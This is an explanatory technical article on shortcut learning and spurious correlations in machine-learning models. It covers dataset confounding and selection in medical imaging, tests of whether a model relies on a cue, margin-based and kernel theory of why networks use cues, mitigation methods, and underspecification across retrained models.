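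An investigator can test for confounding by holding the suspected common cause fixed. Within one hospital system, a token that only identifies the system cannot help predict pneumonia. But Zech and colleagues found another common cause within Mount Sinai, the hospital department, which was linked to both the scanner manufacturer and the pneumonia rate. Among portable X-rays, 41.1% of those from inpatient wards showed pneumonia, compared with 32.8% of those from the emergency department.

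Selection has a different diagram, in which arrows run from both the cue and the label to whether an image enters the dataset. Suppose a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, of which 200 are malignant, and doctors have marked 30% of each kind in ink. Ink and cancer are unrelated here, with 60 marked cancers and 240 marked benign lesions. If curators discard the marked benign images because they consider them spoiled, every remaining marked image shows a cancer, compared with 20% of the unmarked ones. *Skin Deep Unlearning* (2021) deliberately created a strong ink bias in much the same way, by removing marked benign lesions from ISIC data and duplicating the marked malignant ones.

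Ink can correlate with cancer without any selection or confounder. A malignant lesion tends to look suspicious, so a doctor plans a biopsy and marks the spot. This causal chain from disease to ink produces a world-induced correlation that will reappear in any representative sample from that doctor's clinic. The correlation would disappear at a clinic that marks every lesion. Whether a correlation counts as world-induced therefore depends on the population, and an investigator has to say which population the data should represent.

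### Balancing, reweighting and collecting

The simplest way to remove a spurious correlation is to select data in which the cue is not correlated with the label. Zech and colleagues drew five sets of 20,000 patients, each half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH. The overall pneumonia rate was always 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. They trained a network on each set and tested it on new patients from the same two hospitals and on patients from Indiana.

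| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced set gave the worst result at the familiar hospitals and the best at the new one. Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia, so the differences within the last column are uncertain. The gap between the two test results is better evidence because it was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets and nearly zero for the balanced one.

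Pfau and colleagues selected a balanced set of skin images, in which ink was equally common in every diagnosis. They blanked out the lesions in test images, leaving only the ink. The network trained on the original data gave the same diagnosis as before for 52% of the images, whereas the one trained on balanced data changed its prediction to "Other" for 79%. Balancing lowered AUC on ordinary held-out images only slightly, from 0.757 to 0.746.

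Reweighting keeps every image but counts the rare combinations more heavily. Giving each image with label y and cue s the weight

w(y, s) = P(y) P(s) / P(y, s)

makes the label and the cue independent in the weighted data. In Waterbirds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land gets a weight of 14.7, and each of the 1,057 waterbirds on water gets 0.27. This creates no new information about waterbirds on land. By the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², the 1,113 waterbird images are now worth about 101 equally weighted ones. A large network may also just memorise the 56 images, a tendency that Steinmann and colleagues note in models with many parameters. And if a combination is missing altogether, there is nothing to reweight.

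Collecting conflict examples adds information. They are easy to collect for surgical ink. In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) photographed 130 lesions with and without a surgical marking. The marked photographs of the 107 benign moles in that set are conflict examples for any dataset in which ink is correlated with melanoma. Conflict examples are much harder to collect for hospitals, because someone who wants more pneumonia cases from NIH has to go through about 83 images to find one.

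All three remedies work only once someone has identified the cue. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell emergency X-rays from inpatient ones with 100% accuracy. The emergency scanner's images were stored with inverted colours and distinctive text, but Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

A dataset may also contain several cues. In NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of 49 image regions were each enough for a network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so painting over the token would achieve little. Balancing by hospital works better because it breaks the link between the label and all of these cues at once. Cues without a common source are harder to balance. Seven artifacts that can each be present or absent, combined with two labels, make 256 groups, so the 872 atlas images would average only 3.4 per group.

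Some correlations are also worth keeping. Bell and Wang point out that the brightness of the night can help predict the tides, although the moon causes both. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* warns that removing everything around a lesion may discard legitimate context from the nearby skin. If a cue predicts the label better than the core feature does, removing it lowers held-out accuracy.

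However, that loss of accuracy may not matter in practice. A network trained on the full Mount Sinai and NIH data had an AUC of 0.931 on the two together, but 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, about the same as networks trained on one hospital alone. Information about the hospital helped the network rank Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients, but doctors at either hospital don't need to compare patients between the two.

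### Why an association does not establish a shortcut

These counts don't show that a trained model uses the cue. For example, *UNMASK* includes a pattern for sentence pairs in which one sentence contains "always" or "every" and the other contains "never" or "no". The pattern is associated with the label "contradiction" at an odds ratio of 10, but neither of the two tested language models relied on it.

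A model can treat a feature as evidence for a label even when the two are negatively correlated in the dataset. In the photographs that Pfau and colleagues used, ink appeared less often in images of melanomas than in images overall, yet their network seemed to treat ink as evidence for melanoma. They suggest that the network confused ink with skin pigment, but they did not test this.

Winkler and colleagues had good evidence about a model but none about its training data. They tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe. It correctly cleared 84.1% of the benign moles without ink, but 45.8% of the same moles with ink. They suspect that ink was especially common on the melanomas among its more than 120,000 training images. According to *Skin Deep Unlearning*, those images are proprietary, so outside researchers cannot check this by counting how often ink appears on melanomas and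 on benign moles.

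## Showing that a model relies on a shortcut, and reducing that reliance

Winkler and colleagues had photographs of the same moles with and without ink markings, so they could show that a skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink even though they hadn't seen its training data. Few investigators have such pairs, so most start with weaker tests. The result of any of these tests applies only to the model tested, because another model from the same pipeline may rely on the cue more or less.

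### Accuracy on conflict examples

The easiest test is to measure accuracy on conflict examples, because many datasets already contain some. A classifier that used only the bird would do as well on these as on matched images if the birds were equally easy to recognise in both. *UNMASK* applies the same idea to text. It takes examples that contain a word pattern but lack the label that usually goes with it, and checks whether the classifier assigns that label to them more often than to examples without the pattern.

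Sometimes the most accurate rule for the training data follows the cue on conflict examples. In Case 2 of the two-feature example, it did so in every conflict because the cue was the better predictor. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) therefore compare a network's reliance on the cue with that of the best possible classifier. They trained networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird indicated the right label 99% of the time and the background's reliability varied. As the background became more reliable, the networks' accuracy on conflict examples fell much further than the best possible classifier's would have.

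Conflict examples, in which two features point to different answers, show which feature determines the model's prediction, but not how much the model uses each feature on ordinary inputs. Suppose a model adds up its evidence and gives texture a weight of 3 and shape a weight of 2. It will follow texture in every conflict, although shape supplies 40% of the evidence when the two agree. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) makes this objection to a well-known 2019 test, in which Geirhos and others gave pictures of one object the texture of another. Image networks more often named the texture, and people more often named the shape.

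The shape in those pictures was also easier to recognise than the texture. Kim et al. (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, report that people identified the shape with 78% accuracy and the texture with 42%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) adds that the transferred textures included colours and pieces of outline, so a network that chose the "texture" label may have been using those.

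### Removing the cue or showing it alone

Removing the cue is a more direct test of whether the model needs it on ordinary inputs. The experiment that filled in either the bird or the background of Waterbirds images did this, so the model saw only the other part. But an image with a blank region is unlike anything in the training data, and that alone may lower accuracy. If a model can label a background with no bird in front of it, it can use the background, but it may not do so when a bird is present.

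Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, replace the core feature with an unrelated one, which avoids leaving a blank region. For example, they take a picture of a boat on a blue background and replace the boat with a truck. They measure reliance as the covariance between the model's output on these altered inputs and the original labels. This covariance is zero for a model that ignores the background.

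Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, planted five correlations by choosing which clips to include, then tested each using recordings with and without the cue. In one dataset, every applause clip also contained laughter, and no clip from the other four classes did. They trained a small network on top of a fixed, pretrained audio model, then tested it on new applause clips with and without laughter. The table gives the average of recall on the target class and recall on all other clips. The last column gives the same difference for models trained on clips without the planted correlation.

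| Target and cue | Cue present | Cue absent | Difference | Difference for models trained without the correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applause, laughter | 0.943 | 0.868 | 0.075 | −0.098 |
| Dog, clock | 0.791 | 0.797 | −0.006 | −0.035 |
| Bird, wind | 0.889 | 0.713 | 0.176 | 0.083 |
| Car, male speech | 0.897 | 0.767 | 0.130 | 0.006 |
| Liquid, female speech | 0.847 | 0.579 | 0.268 | 0.000 |

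The drop was statistically significant for every pair except the dog and the clock. In the training data, the sound of a clock identified the dog clips perfectly, yet the classifier did no better when a clock was audible. Each test set contained only 50 dog clips, which may have been too few to detect a slight reliance on clocks.

The clips of the other classes were the same in both tests, so the whole change comes from the target clips. Recall on those clips changed by twice the amount shown, falling by about 54 percentage points for liquid sounds. However, the target clips with and without the cue were different recordings, so one set may have been easier than the other. The last column helps to check this. Bird clips with wind were easier even for a model that had never trained on the correlation, which could account for almost half of the difference for birds. Applause clips with laughter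 were harder for such a model, so 0.075 probably understates how much the model trained on the correlation relied on laughter.

### Inputs that differ only in the cue

The best evidence comes from pairs of inputs that are identical except for the cue. If the prediction changes, the cue must have caused the change. *UNMASK* creates such pairs for text. One language model rewrites an example to remove a word pattern without changing the correct label, a short program confirms that the pattern is gone, and a second language model checks that the label still holds. *UNMASK* then runs the classifier on both versions and counts the pattern as a shortcut if removing it lowers the probability of the associated label significantly and by more than a set minimum.

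The main experiment used MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. *UNMASK* found ten patterns associated with a label. After training on this dataset, BERT, a language model from 2018, relied on nine of them, while the similar model RoBERTa relied on only six. Three patterns that BERT used as signs of contradiction had almost no effect on RoBERTa. Counting patterns in the data could not have revealed this difference, because both models trained on the same examples.

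Five of the ten word patterns appeared in enough examples to be tested in one collection of film reviews, and eight did in the other. BERT relied on none of them by this standard. It may still have used other sentiment words, because the rewritten reviews had to express the same opinion and so presumably contained other words of praise or complaint. The test shows only that BERT did not need the particular words tested.

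Even a careful edit can change more than the cue. In a manual check of 100 accepted edits, the original label was still correct in 94. Edits often removed several patterns at once, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. In a dataset of online comments, for example, all ten patterns passed the test when edits could remove several together, but only nine passed for BERT when each edit had to leave the other patterns in place.

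Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, adds a control for the disturbance that any edit causes. To test whether a classifier uses water backgrounds, an investigator would replace some with land and others with a different stretch of water. The second edit is a placebo, and the background counts as a cue only if the first edit changes the output more. The placebo must be the same kind of edit because any large edit tends to change the output for an image that the model classifies with extreme confidence.

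### Evidence that does not settle the question

Low accuracy on new data is a common reason to suspect a shortcut, but it has many other causes, such as blurrier images or a different standard for assigning labels. In the audio study, the dog classifier trained on clips with clocks scored 0.797 on clips without them, while the one trained on clips without clocks scored 0.856. This gap does not by itself show that the first classifier relied on clocks, since it scored no higher on clips with clocks than on clips without them.

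A saliency map is meant to highlight the parts of an input that most affect a model's output, but a highlighted background doesn't prove that the model uses the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested saliency maps and similar methods on models deliberately trained to rely on planted cues. The methods did not reliably reveal a cue that the user wasn't already looking for, especially one that is hard to see, such as a blurred background. They also pointed to cues that the model did not use.

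Explanations are more useful for suggesting cues to test. Bolaños and colleagues isolated the moments in each clip that most affected the classifier, had six audio-language models describe them, and kept the descriptions that recurred. The method identified three of the four learned shortcuts. For the bird classifier, it produced only "continuous sound", which a listener could have identified as wind. It also listed a "beep" for an applause classifier trained without laughter, apparently because the cut-up clips contained fragments of music.

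Researchers can test whether a model's internal activations contain information about the background by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the background from them. A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the background, although this is a common argument, because a network can carry information that has no effect on its answer. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance* notes that information about shape can remain in a network's intermediate activations even when texture decides the output. Similarly, an engineer can retrain only the last layer of a bird classifier so that it stops relying on the background. The activations below that layer don't change, so a probe trained on them would predict the background just as well as before.

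### Why networks use cues they do not need

If the core feature determines the label, a network could ignore the cue and still get every training example right. Geirhos and colleagues compared networks' preference for shortcuts to the linguistic "principle of least effort", which leads speakers to shorten "airplane" to "plane". The comparison leaves open what makes a feature easy for a network.

Hermann and colleagues distinguish a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. They built datasets with two hidden features, a core feature and a cue, and made the cue more available by multiplying its values. When the core feature was right 90% of the time and the cue was right 85% of the time but 64 times larger, the networks relied on the cue more than the best possible classifier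 would. Adding layers increased this bias.

In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more pixels. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and found that a network relied too heavily on the larger shape even when it was less predictive. Backgrounds usually cover more of a photograph than birds do. When the researchers reduced the background's area in Waterbirds or removed its colour, accuracy on conflict examples improved.

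They also derived a formula for very wide networks with two layers. Let μ be the distance from zero to each class's average value for a feature, in standard deviations, and let a be the factor by which the feature's values are multiplied. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product aμ. Predictivities of 90% and 85% correspond to μ = 1.28 and μ = 1.04, so the weaker feature has more influence once its a is more than 1.24 times the other feature's. The proof uses several approximations and shows which feature has more influence, but not how much more. By the same proof, networks without nonlinear units have no such bias.

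### The max-margin argument

Puli and colleagues show that even a linear model can rely more on the cue than on a core feature that predicts the label perfectly. The label y is 1 or −1, and the core feature equals y. The cue equals B·y on matched examples and −B·y on conflict examples, where B is greater than 1. The remaining features are random noise. A linear model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results to get its output f(x). The margin on an example is y·f(x), which is positive when the model's answer is right and increases with its confidence in the right answer.

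1. The usual training loss is log(1 + e^(−margin)). It keeps falling as the margin grows and never reaches zero, so training keeps enlarging the weights.
2. If the model can get every training example right, the weights approach the direction of the max-margin solution. This is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every example a margin of at least 1.
3. A model that uses only the core feature needs a weight of 1 on it, so its sum of squares is 1.
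4. The cue needs a weight of only 1/B to give matched examples the same margin. But it gives conflict examples a margin of −1.
5. The noise features can correct those errors. Each training example has its own random noise pattern, so weights built from the patterns of the conflict examples raise the margins of those examples a lot and barely change the others. With d noise features, the intended increase grows in proportion to d, and the side effects on other examples grow only with √d.

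For example, suppose there are 4,000 training examples, including 10 conflict examples, with 3,000 noise features and B = 10. A weight of 0.2 on the cue adds 2 to the margin of each matched example and subtracts 2 from the margin of each conflict example. Noise weights can then add 4 to the margin of each conflict example while changing the other margins by only about 0.2. Every example now has a margin of about 2, and the sum of squared weights is 0.09 instead of 1. If we ignore the small random changes, the combination of all the features that reaches this margin with the smallest sum of squared weights gets 98% of a matched example's margin from the cue and only 2% from the core feature.

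This model gets all 10 training conflict examples right by memorising their noise. A new conflict example has different noise, so the model follows the cue and gets it wrong.

Puli and colleagues prove that the max-margin solution depends more on the cue than on the core feature if conflict examples make up less than a tenth of a large training set, there are enough noise features, and B is large enough. The model doesn't need more weights than training examples. This result is consistent with Hermann and colleagues' finding that linear networks are nearly unbiased, because the data in that experiment had no separate noise features that the networks could use to memorise exceptions.

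Puli and colleagues instead propose training for uniform margins, so that every example has the same margin. A model that uses only the core feature does this exactly. A model that uses the cue gives matched examples a larger margin than conflict examples, unless its noise weights exactly make up the difference. In the example above, they did so only approximately. When there are more examples than features, the noise weights can't do this exactly, and Puli and colleagues prove that the only linear model with uniform margins uses the core feature alone.

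### Causes other than the margin

The max-margin argument depends on a loss that always rewards larger margins. Bombari and Mondelli study linear regression with squared error, which penalises outputs that are too large as well as those that are too small. The model's expected reliance on the cue is zero when there is no penalty on the weights and enough data for a unique solution. Reliance appears when developers add a ridge penalty, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights.

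A case with two features shows why. Suppose the label equals the core feature, the cue has a correlation of 0.9 with it, both features have variance 1, and data are unlimited. The weight on the cue is then 0.9λ / ((1 + λ)² − 0.81).

| Penalty λ | Weight on the core feature | Weight on the cue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Splitting weight between two similar features lowers the sum of squared weights, so a moderate penalty on that sum shifts some weight to the cue. A very large penalty shrinks both weights and makes the model nearly useless.

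Developers use ridge penalties because these penalties often reduce held-out error when training data are limited and noisy. Bombari and Mondelli prove that, with enough examples per feature, the penalty with the lowest held-out loss falls in the range where increasing the penalty increases reliance on the cue. A developer who tunes the penalty on ordinary held-out data will therefore choose a model that relies on the cue to some extent. Bombari and Mondelli also show that one type of network with many more weights than examples behaves like a penalised linear model even without an added penalty.

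*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) traces reliance on a shortcut to the uneven numbers of matched and conflict examples. The paper uses the neural tangent kernel, which describes how learning from one example changes a network's output on others. The kernel splits what a network can learn into patterns called eigenfunctions, and the network learns those with larger eigenvalues faster. In a linear network whose training examples form clusters, the patterns for the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues. Matched examples form the large clusters in a dataset like Waterbirds, so the network learns the cue first.

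The cue can keep its influence after training has finished. If the cluster centres lie at right angles to each other, the final weight on a cluster's direction is

πm / (v + πm²),

where π is the cluster's share of the examples, m is the distance of its centre from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. Take m = 1, a cluster with 45% of the examples and another with 5%. If the clusters are tight (v = 0.01), their weights are 0.98 and 0.83. If they are spread out (v = 1), the weights are 0.31 and 0.05, so the larger cluster has more than six times the influence.

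Lim and colleagues derived this result for squared error, so a tendency to keep increasing margins cannot explain it. The result is compatible with the theorem about uniform margins because that theorem assumes that the core feature has exactly the same value for every example in a class. Real birds of one class vary, so there may be no linear model that gives them all the same margin.

### Training for the worst-off group and retraining the last layer

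The main remedies predate 2025. Group DRO (Sagawa et al., 2019) minimises the loss on the group where the model does worst, so a model that already does well on images where the shortcut cue matches the label can't improve its score by becoming more confident about them. To use the method, someone must label the cue in every training image.

Just Train Twice (2021) removed that requirement for the training data. It trains an ordinary model, assumes that most of its mistakes are conflict examples, and gives those examples more weight when training a second model. This assumption can fail. *UNMASK* could not use the method on its dataset of online comments because the first model misclassified only about 3% of the training examples. The method also usually needs group labels in the validation data to choose its settings. Puli and colleagues tested it without these labels on CelebA, a dataset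 of faces in which gender is a cue for hair colour. The method's worst-group accuracy was 53.3%, compared with 57.5% for ordinary training.

Puli and colleagues point out that, in theory, giving rare examples a fixed extra weight leads to the same max-margin solution as no weighting if training continues until the model separates the classes. Discarding examples in which the shortcut matches the label can change the solution, but it leaves less data to learn from.

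Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson found in 2022 that retraining only the last layer can be enough to reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut. Their method, deep feature reweighting, keeps the rest of the network fixed and fits a new last layer on data with equal numbers of examples from every group. It works if the network has already learned to represent the core feature but its last layer gives too much weight to the shortcut.

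*UNMASK* used the patterns that passed its tests to form these groups automatically. In a dataset of online comments, where mentions of certain identities are a cue for toxicity, retraining BERT's last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8% and lowered average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues had reached a worst-group accuracy of 70.1% with hand-labelled groups.

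On MultiNLI, the same remedy, retraining only the last layer, lowered BERT's ordinary accuracy by 3.4 points without making it more robust. The researchers' explanation is that this retraining cannot reweight sentence patterns that are spread across the dataset's three labels. A method that worked better trains the main model together with a small one that has access only to the word patterns, so training pushes the main model less toward learning them. This raised BERT's accuracy by 12.6 points, to 65.0%, on HANS, a test in which shared words no longer indicate that one sentence follows from another.

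In *ShortcutProbe*, Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025) retrain the last layer without group labels. They collect examples that the model gives the same label even though they belong to different classes, and search its activations for features these examples share. They then retrain the layer so that those features alone no longer predict the label. A possible weakness is that the examples may also share a core feature. A land bird may look like a waterbird because of its long bill rather than the background, and the method could then suppress a feature needed for correct classification.

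### Margin control and regularization

Puli and colleagues turned their uniform-margin idea into four loss functions. The simplest adds λ·f(x)² to the usual loss, which penalizes very confident outputs. All four improved worst-group accuracy over ordinary training on every dataset tested. When the researchers chose settings without group labels, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 69.1% with ordinary training and 74.5% to 78.7% with the four losses. On CelebA, it was 57.5% with ordinary training and 70.3% to 76.7% with the four losses. These figures are averages over only two seeds.

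Tuning ordinary training can have a similar effect. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy varied by more than 20 points with the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. Puli and colleagues think high values of both make training unstable enough to stop margins from growing. This may also help explain why Barsbey and colleagues found less reliance on colour at high learning rates.

Margin control reduces a model's reliance on a shortcut cue but may not remove it. Lim and colleagues prove that as the penalty on f(x)² becomes very strong, a linear network makes the same decisions as one trained with squared error. Their cluster formula shows that such a network can still favour the cue.

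Ordinary regularization, which penalises large weights, is a less dependable remedy. *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo, 2025) tests regularization on models with three kinds of input: known causes of the label, unknown causes and a cue. The penalties include L1, which tends to set weights to exactly zero, and L2, the ridge penalty, both applied only to the unknown causes and the cue. They also include causal effect regularization, which penalises each input more heavily the smaller its estimated effect on the label.

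All the methods worked in a linear model when the cue was correlated only with the known causes. The model could then get the same information from unpenalized inputs. When the cue was correlated with an unknown cause, or was a noisy copy of the label, only causal effect regularization worked. But in that experiment the researchers set the cue's effect to 0.001 and every other input's effect to 1, so they effectively specified which input was the cue.

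In the case with an unknown cause, L1 and L2 penalties made the model rely more on the cue. Hong and colleagues also state a theorem that L2 can never increase the weight on a cue, which is hard to reconcile with this result. In the regression table above, the weight on the cue rises from 0 to 0.31 as the penalty increases, which contradicts the theorem. The proof shows only that L2 shrinks certain combinations of weights, and an individual weight can still grow.

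Results on real data were mixed. On coloured digits, where the relationship between colour and label was reversed between training and test, a stronger penalty raised the AUC by almost 0.9. On MultiNLI, penalties strong enough to reduce reliance on negation words also made predictions worse. In a small neural network, regularization failed even when the cue was correlated only with known causes.

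### Suppressing one of several cues

Most of these remedies target known cues. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* warns that removing a known shortcut can lead a model to rely on others. Zhiheng Li and colleagues named this the Whac-a-Mole effect in 2023. One of their datasets, UrbanCars, has two cues, the background and an object next to the car. Reducing a model's reliance on one can increase errors caused by the other.

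Alavi shows that this can happen even if the model gives the remaining cue no more weight than before. In a model that adds up the log-odds from independent features, a core feature that is right 90% of the time contributes log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20, and each of two cues that are right 95% of the time contributes 2.94. The model predicts the right label when the total is positive. The table covers cases where the core feature points to the right label.

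| Misleading cues | Model uses both cues | Model ignores the object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.09 | 5.14 |
| Background only | 2.20 | −0.75 |
| Object only | 2.20 | 5.14 |
| Both | −3.69 | −0.75 |

When only the background is misleading, the object cancels it out and the core feature determines the label. A model that ignores the object gets these images wrong because the object no longer offsets the background. An investigator who looked only at this group would think that the model relied more on the background than before, although the background's weight is still 2.94. The worst case has improved from −3.69 to −0.75, but the label is still wrong.

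Alavi proves that in this kind of model, suppressing another cue never lowers accuracy on the worst combination, although it can lower accuracy on others. The model gets every combination right once the core feature outweighs all the remaining cues together, so suppressing every cue is not always necessary. These results assume that training removes the relevant cue from every example. In simulations that edited only half the examples, 35% of the predicted losses occurred.

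Training on edited inputs also requires accurate edits. If an edit changes the bird as well as the background but keeps the old label, the model learns from a mislabeled example. According to Alavi's formula, if the core feature is right 90% of the time and one remaining cue is right 80% of the time, up to 12.5% of the edits can be wrong in this way before the model starts to fail when that cue is misleading. If the training data contain no noise and no conflict examples for the remaining cue, a single wrong edit can make a max-margin model ignore the core feature.

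Alavi's method repeatedly finds the edit that changes the model's output most, has a person check a sample of those edits, and retrains the model. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, it outperformed methods that use group labels when it had a library of exact edits to choose from. With automatically generated edits, it improved on ordinary training in five of six benchmarks, but the gains were smaller than with exact edits.

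## Testing whether a training pipeline is underspecified

An experiment on one bird classifier can show that it uses the background, but it can't show whether another run of the same training pipeline would produce a classifier that ignores the background. If another run could produce such a classifier with the same held-out accuracy, the pipeline is underspecified.

D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with structural conflict, in which the best predictor on the training distribution has to use the cue. Structural conflict should give identically trained models the same defect, whereas underspecification should make them fail to different degrees or on different inputs.

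D'Amour and colleagues describe underspecification as a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference. A drug study satisfies positivity if every type of patient has some chance of getting the drug and some chance of not getting it. If no patient over 80 got the drug, we cannot tell from the data how well it works at that age. For the bird classifier, positivity means that each kind of bird sometimes appears on each background. In the two-feature example, Case 2 satisfies positivity, but Case 1 violates it because its training data has no conflict examples.

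A defect shared by retrained models does not prove a structural conflict, because when several cues predict the label equally well, a pipeline may favour the same one every time, as Scimeca and colleagues' networks favoured colour. An engineer can test whether the task requires the cue by removing it from the training data, retraining, and checking whether held-out performance falls.

D'Amour and colleagues tried this with networks that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records. They trained fifteen networks, using three types of recurrent unit and five seeds for each. When they shifted the recorded time of day and deleted lab tests unrelated to the diagnosis, performance fell and varied more from one network to another. A structural conflict could have explained these results, since doctors order extra tests for patients they are worried about. But in a preliminary experiment, a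 network trained without timestamps predicted equally well on held-out data, so the networks did not need to use the time of day.

### A forecast that early data leave open

Their clearest example does not involve a neural network. The SIR model of an epidemic divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered. The number of infected people changes at the rate

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D,

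where β is the transmission rate and D is the average number of days for which a person stays infectious. At first nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the rate is about (β − 1/D)I. Infections therefore grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts determine only this difference. The table shows three pairs of values that fit the same early data.

| β | D | Early growth rate, β − 1/D | Reproduction number, βD | Peak share of population infected at once |
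|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.3 | 2.5 | 23% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 0.3 | 4.0 | 40% |

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects when everyone else is susceptible. The standard formula 1 − (1 + ln R)/R gives the last column.

D'Amour and colleagues fitted β and D to simulated early data by gradient descent, which starts from a guess and improves it step by step. The initial guess for D determined which pair of values the procedure returned, and the predicted peaks differed by orders of magnitude. They had generated the data from the same SIR model, so an unrealistic model can't explain the forecast errors. More counts from the same early phase would barely help. Epidemiologists instead use other information, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus, which constrain D directly.

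The same problem occurs in linear models of real data. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait from many genetic variants, some of which occur together so reliably that one can be used in place of another. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for eye pressure, each using different representatives from the clusters of correlated variants. The scores were about equally accurate for British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied much more for non-British participants. The rank correlation between the two accuracies was only 0.135, so choosing the score that worked best for British participants would have helped little in finding one that worked well for the others.

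### The retraining protocol

Unlike in the epidemic example, nobody can list a deep network's equally good solutions by hand, so D'Amour and colleagues sample them by retraining the network.

1. Train the model several times, changing only something that should not matter, such as the seed.
2. Confirm that the resulting models have nearly the same held-out accuracy.
3. Run all of them on stress tests. These can compare subgroups, use inputs from a new source, or change one property of each input.
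4. Check whether the variation in the stress-test results is large, whether held-out accuracy predicts it, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the models.

"Large" needs a comparison, such as the spread in held-out accuracy or the typical gap between two architectures. Predictability matters because, if the models with slightly higher held-out accuracy also did better on the stress test, they would be better by the pipeline's own standard, and a developer could find them without the stress test. The check for systematic differences is meant to rule out luck, since even equally good models get slightly different scores on any finite set of test examples.

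The second step is easy to do badly, because the lack of a significant difference does not show that two models are equally accurate. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four types of network with three optimizers each to forecast the volatility of American shares. Of the 66 pairs of these twelve combinations, 59 had no statistically significant difference in average error. But when the researchers tested for equivalence, only 10 pairs had errors demonstrably within 0.003 of each other, and 45 were within 0.010, on a scale where most of the networks scored about 0.58. An investigator should therefore decide in advance how large a difference still counts as equal.

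### Results from image and language models

In 2020, D'Amour and colleagues applied the protocol to ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The fifty image classifiers mentioned at the start were ResNet-50 networks from this experiment. The researchers also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network already trained on another 300 million images, varying the seed and the method for initializing the new weights. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between runs, both in percentage points. ObjectNet is a separate collection of photographs of familiar objects in unusual positions and settings.

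| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Accuracy varied 24 times as much between ResNet-50 runs on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Accuracy on ordinary images was only weakly correlated with accuracy on corrupted ones, so a developer could not have used it to choose among the networks. BiT was more accurate on both ordinary and corrupted images, but its spread was still 19 times as large when the contrast was changed as on ordinary images.

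However, underspecification explains only a small part of the failure on pixelated images. The average ResNet-50 lost 56 percentage points of accuracy. If the 50 accuracies roughly follow a normal distribution, the best network would be about 5 points above the average, at 25%, so picking it would recover less than a tenth of the loss. The rest of the loss is common to all the networks, and retraining the same pipeline doesn't reduce it.

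The language experiments concerned shortcuts more directly. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. For sentences such as "a doctor is walking", they measured how much higher each of the 100 resulting models rated the similarity to "a woman is walking" than to "a man is walking". For each model, they then correlated these differences with the actual percentage of women in each profession. A model that didn't use gender would show no correlation. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, although the models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.87 to 0.90.

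All 100 models linked gender with professions to some degree, so the model claim is true of each one. The pipeline claim is also true, because the seed determined how closely a model followed the stereotype. In other tests, the seed also affected which shortcut a model learned. The researchers fine-tuned the same five BERT models on MultiNLI, again 20 times each, and all 100 resulting models had between 83.4% and 84.4% accuracy on held-out data. Models that did better on HANS, which tests reliance on shared words, were hardly any better at ignoring irrelevant negations (the correlation between the two scores was about 0.1).

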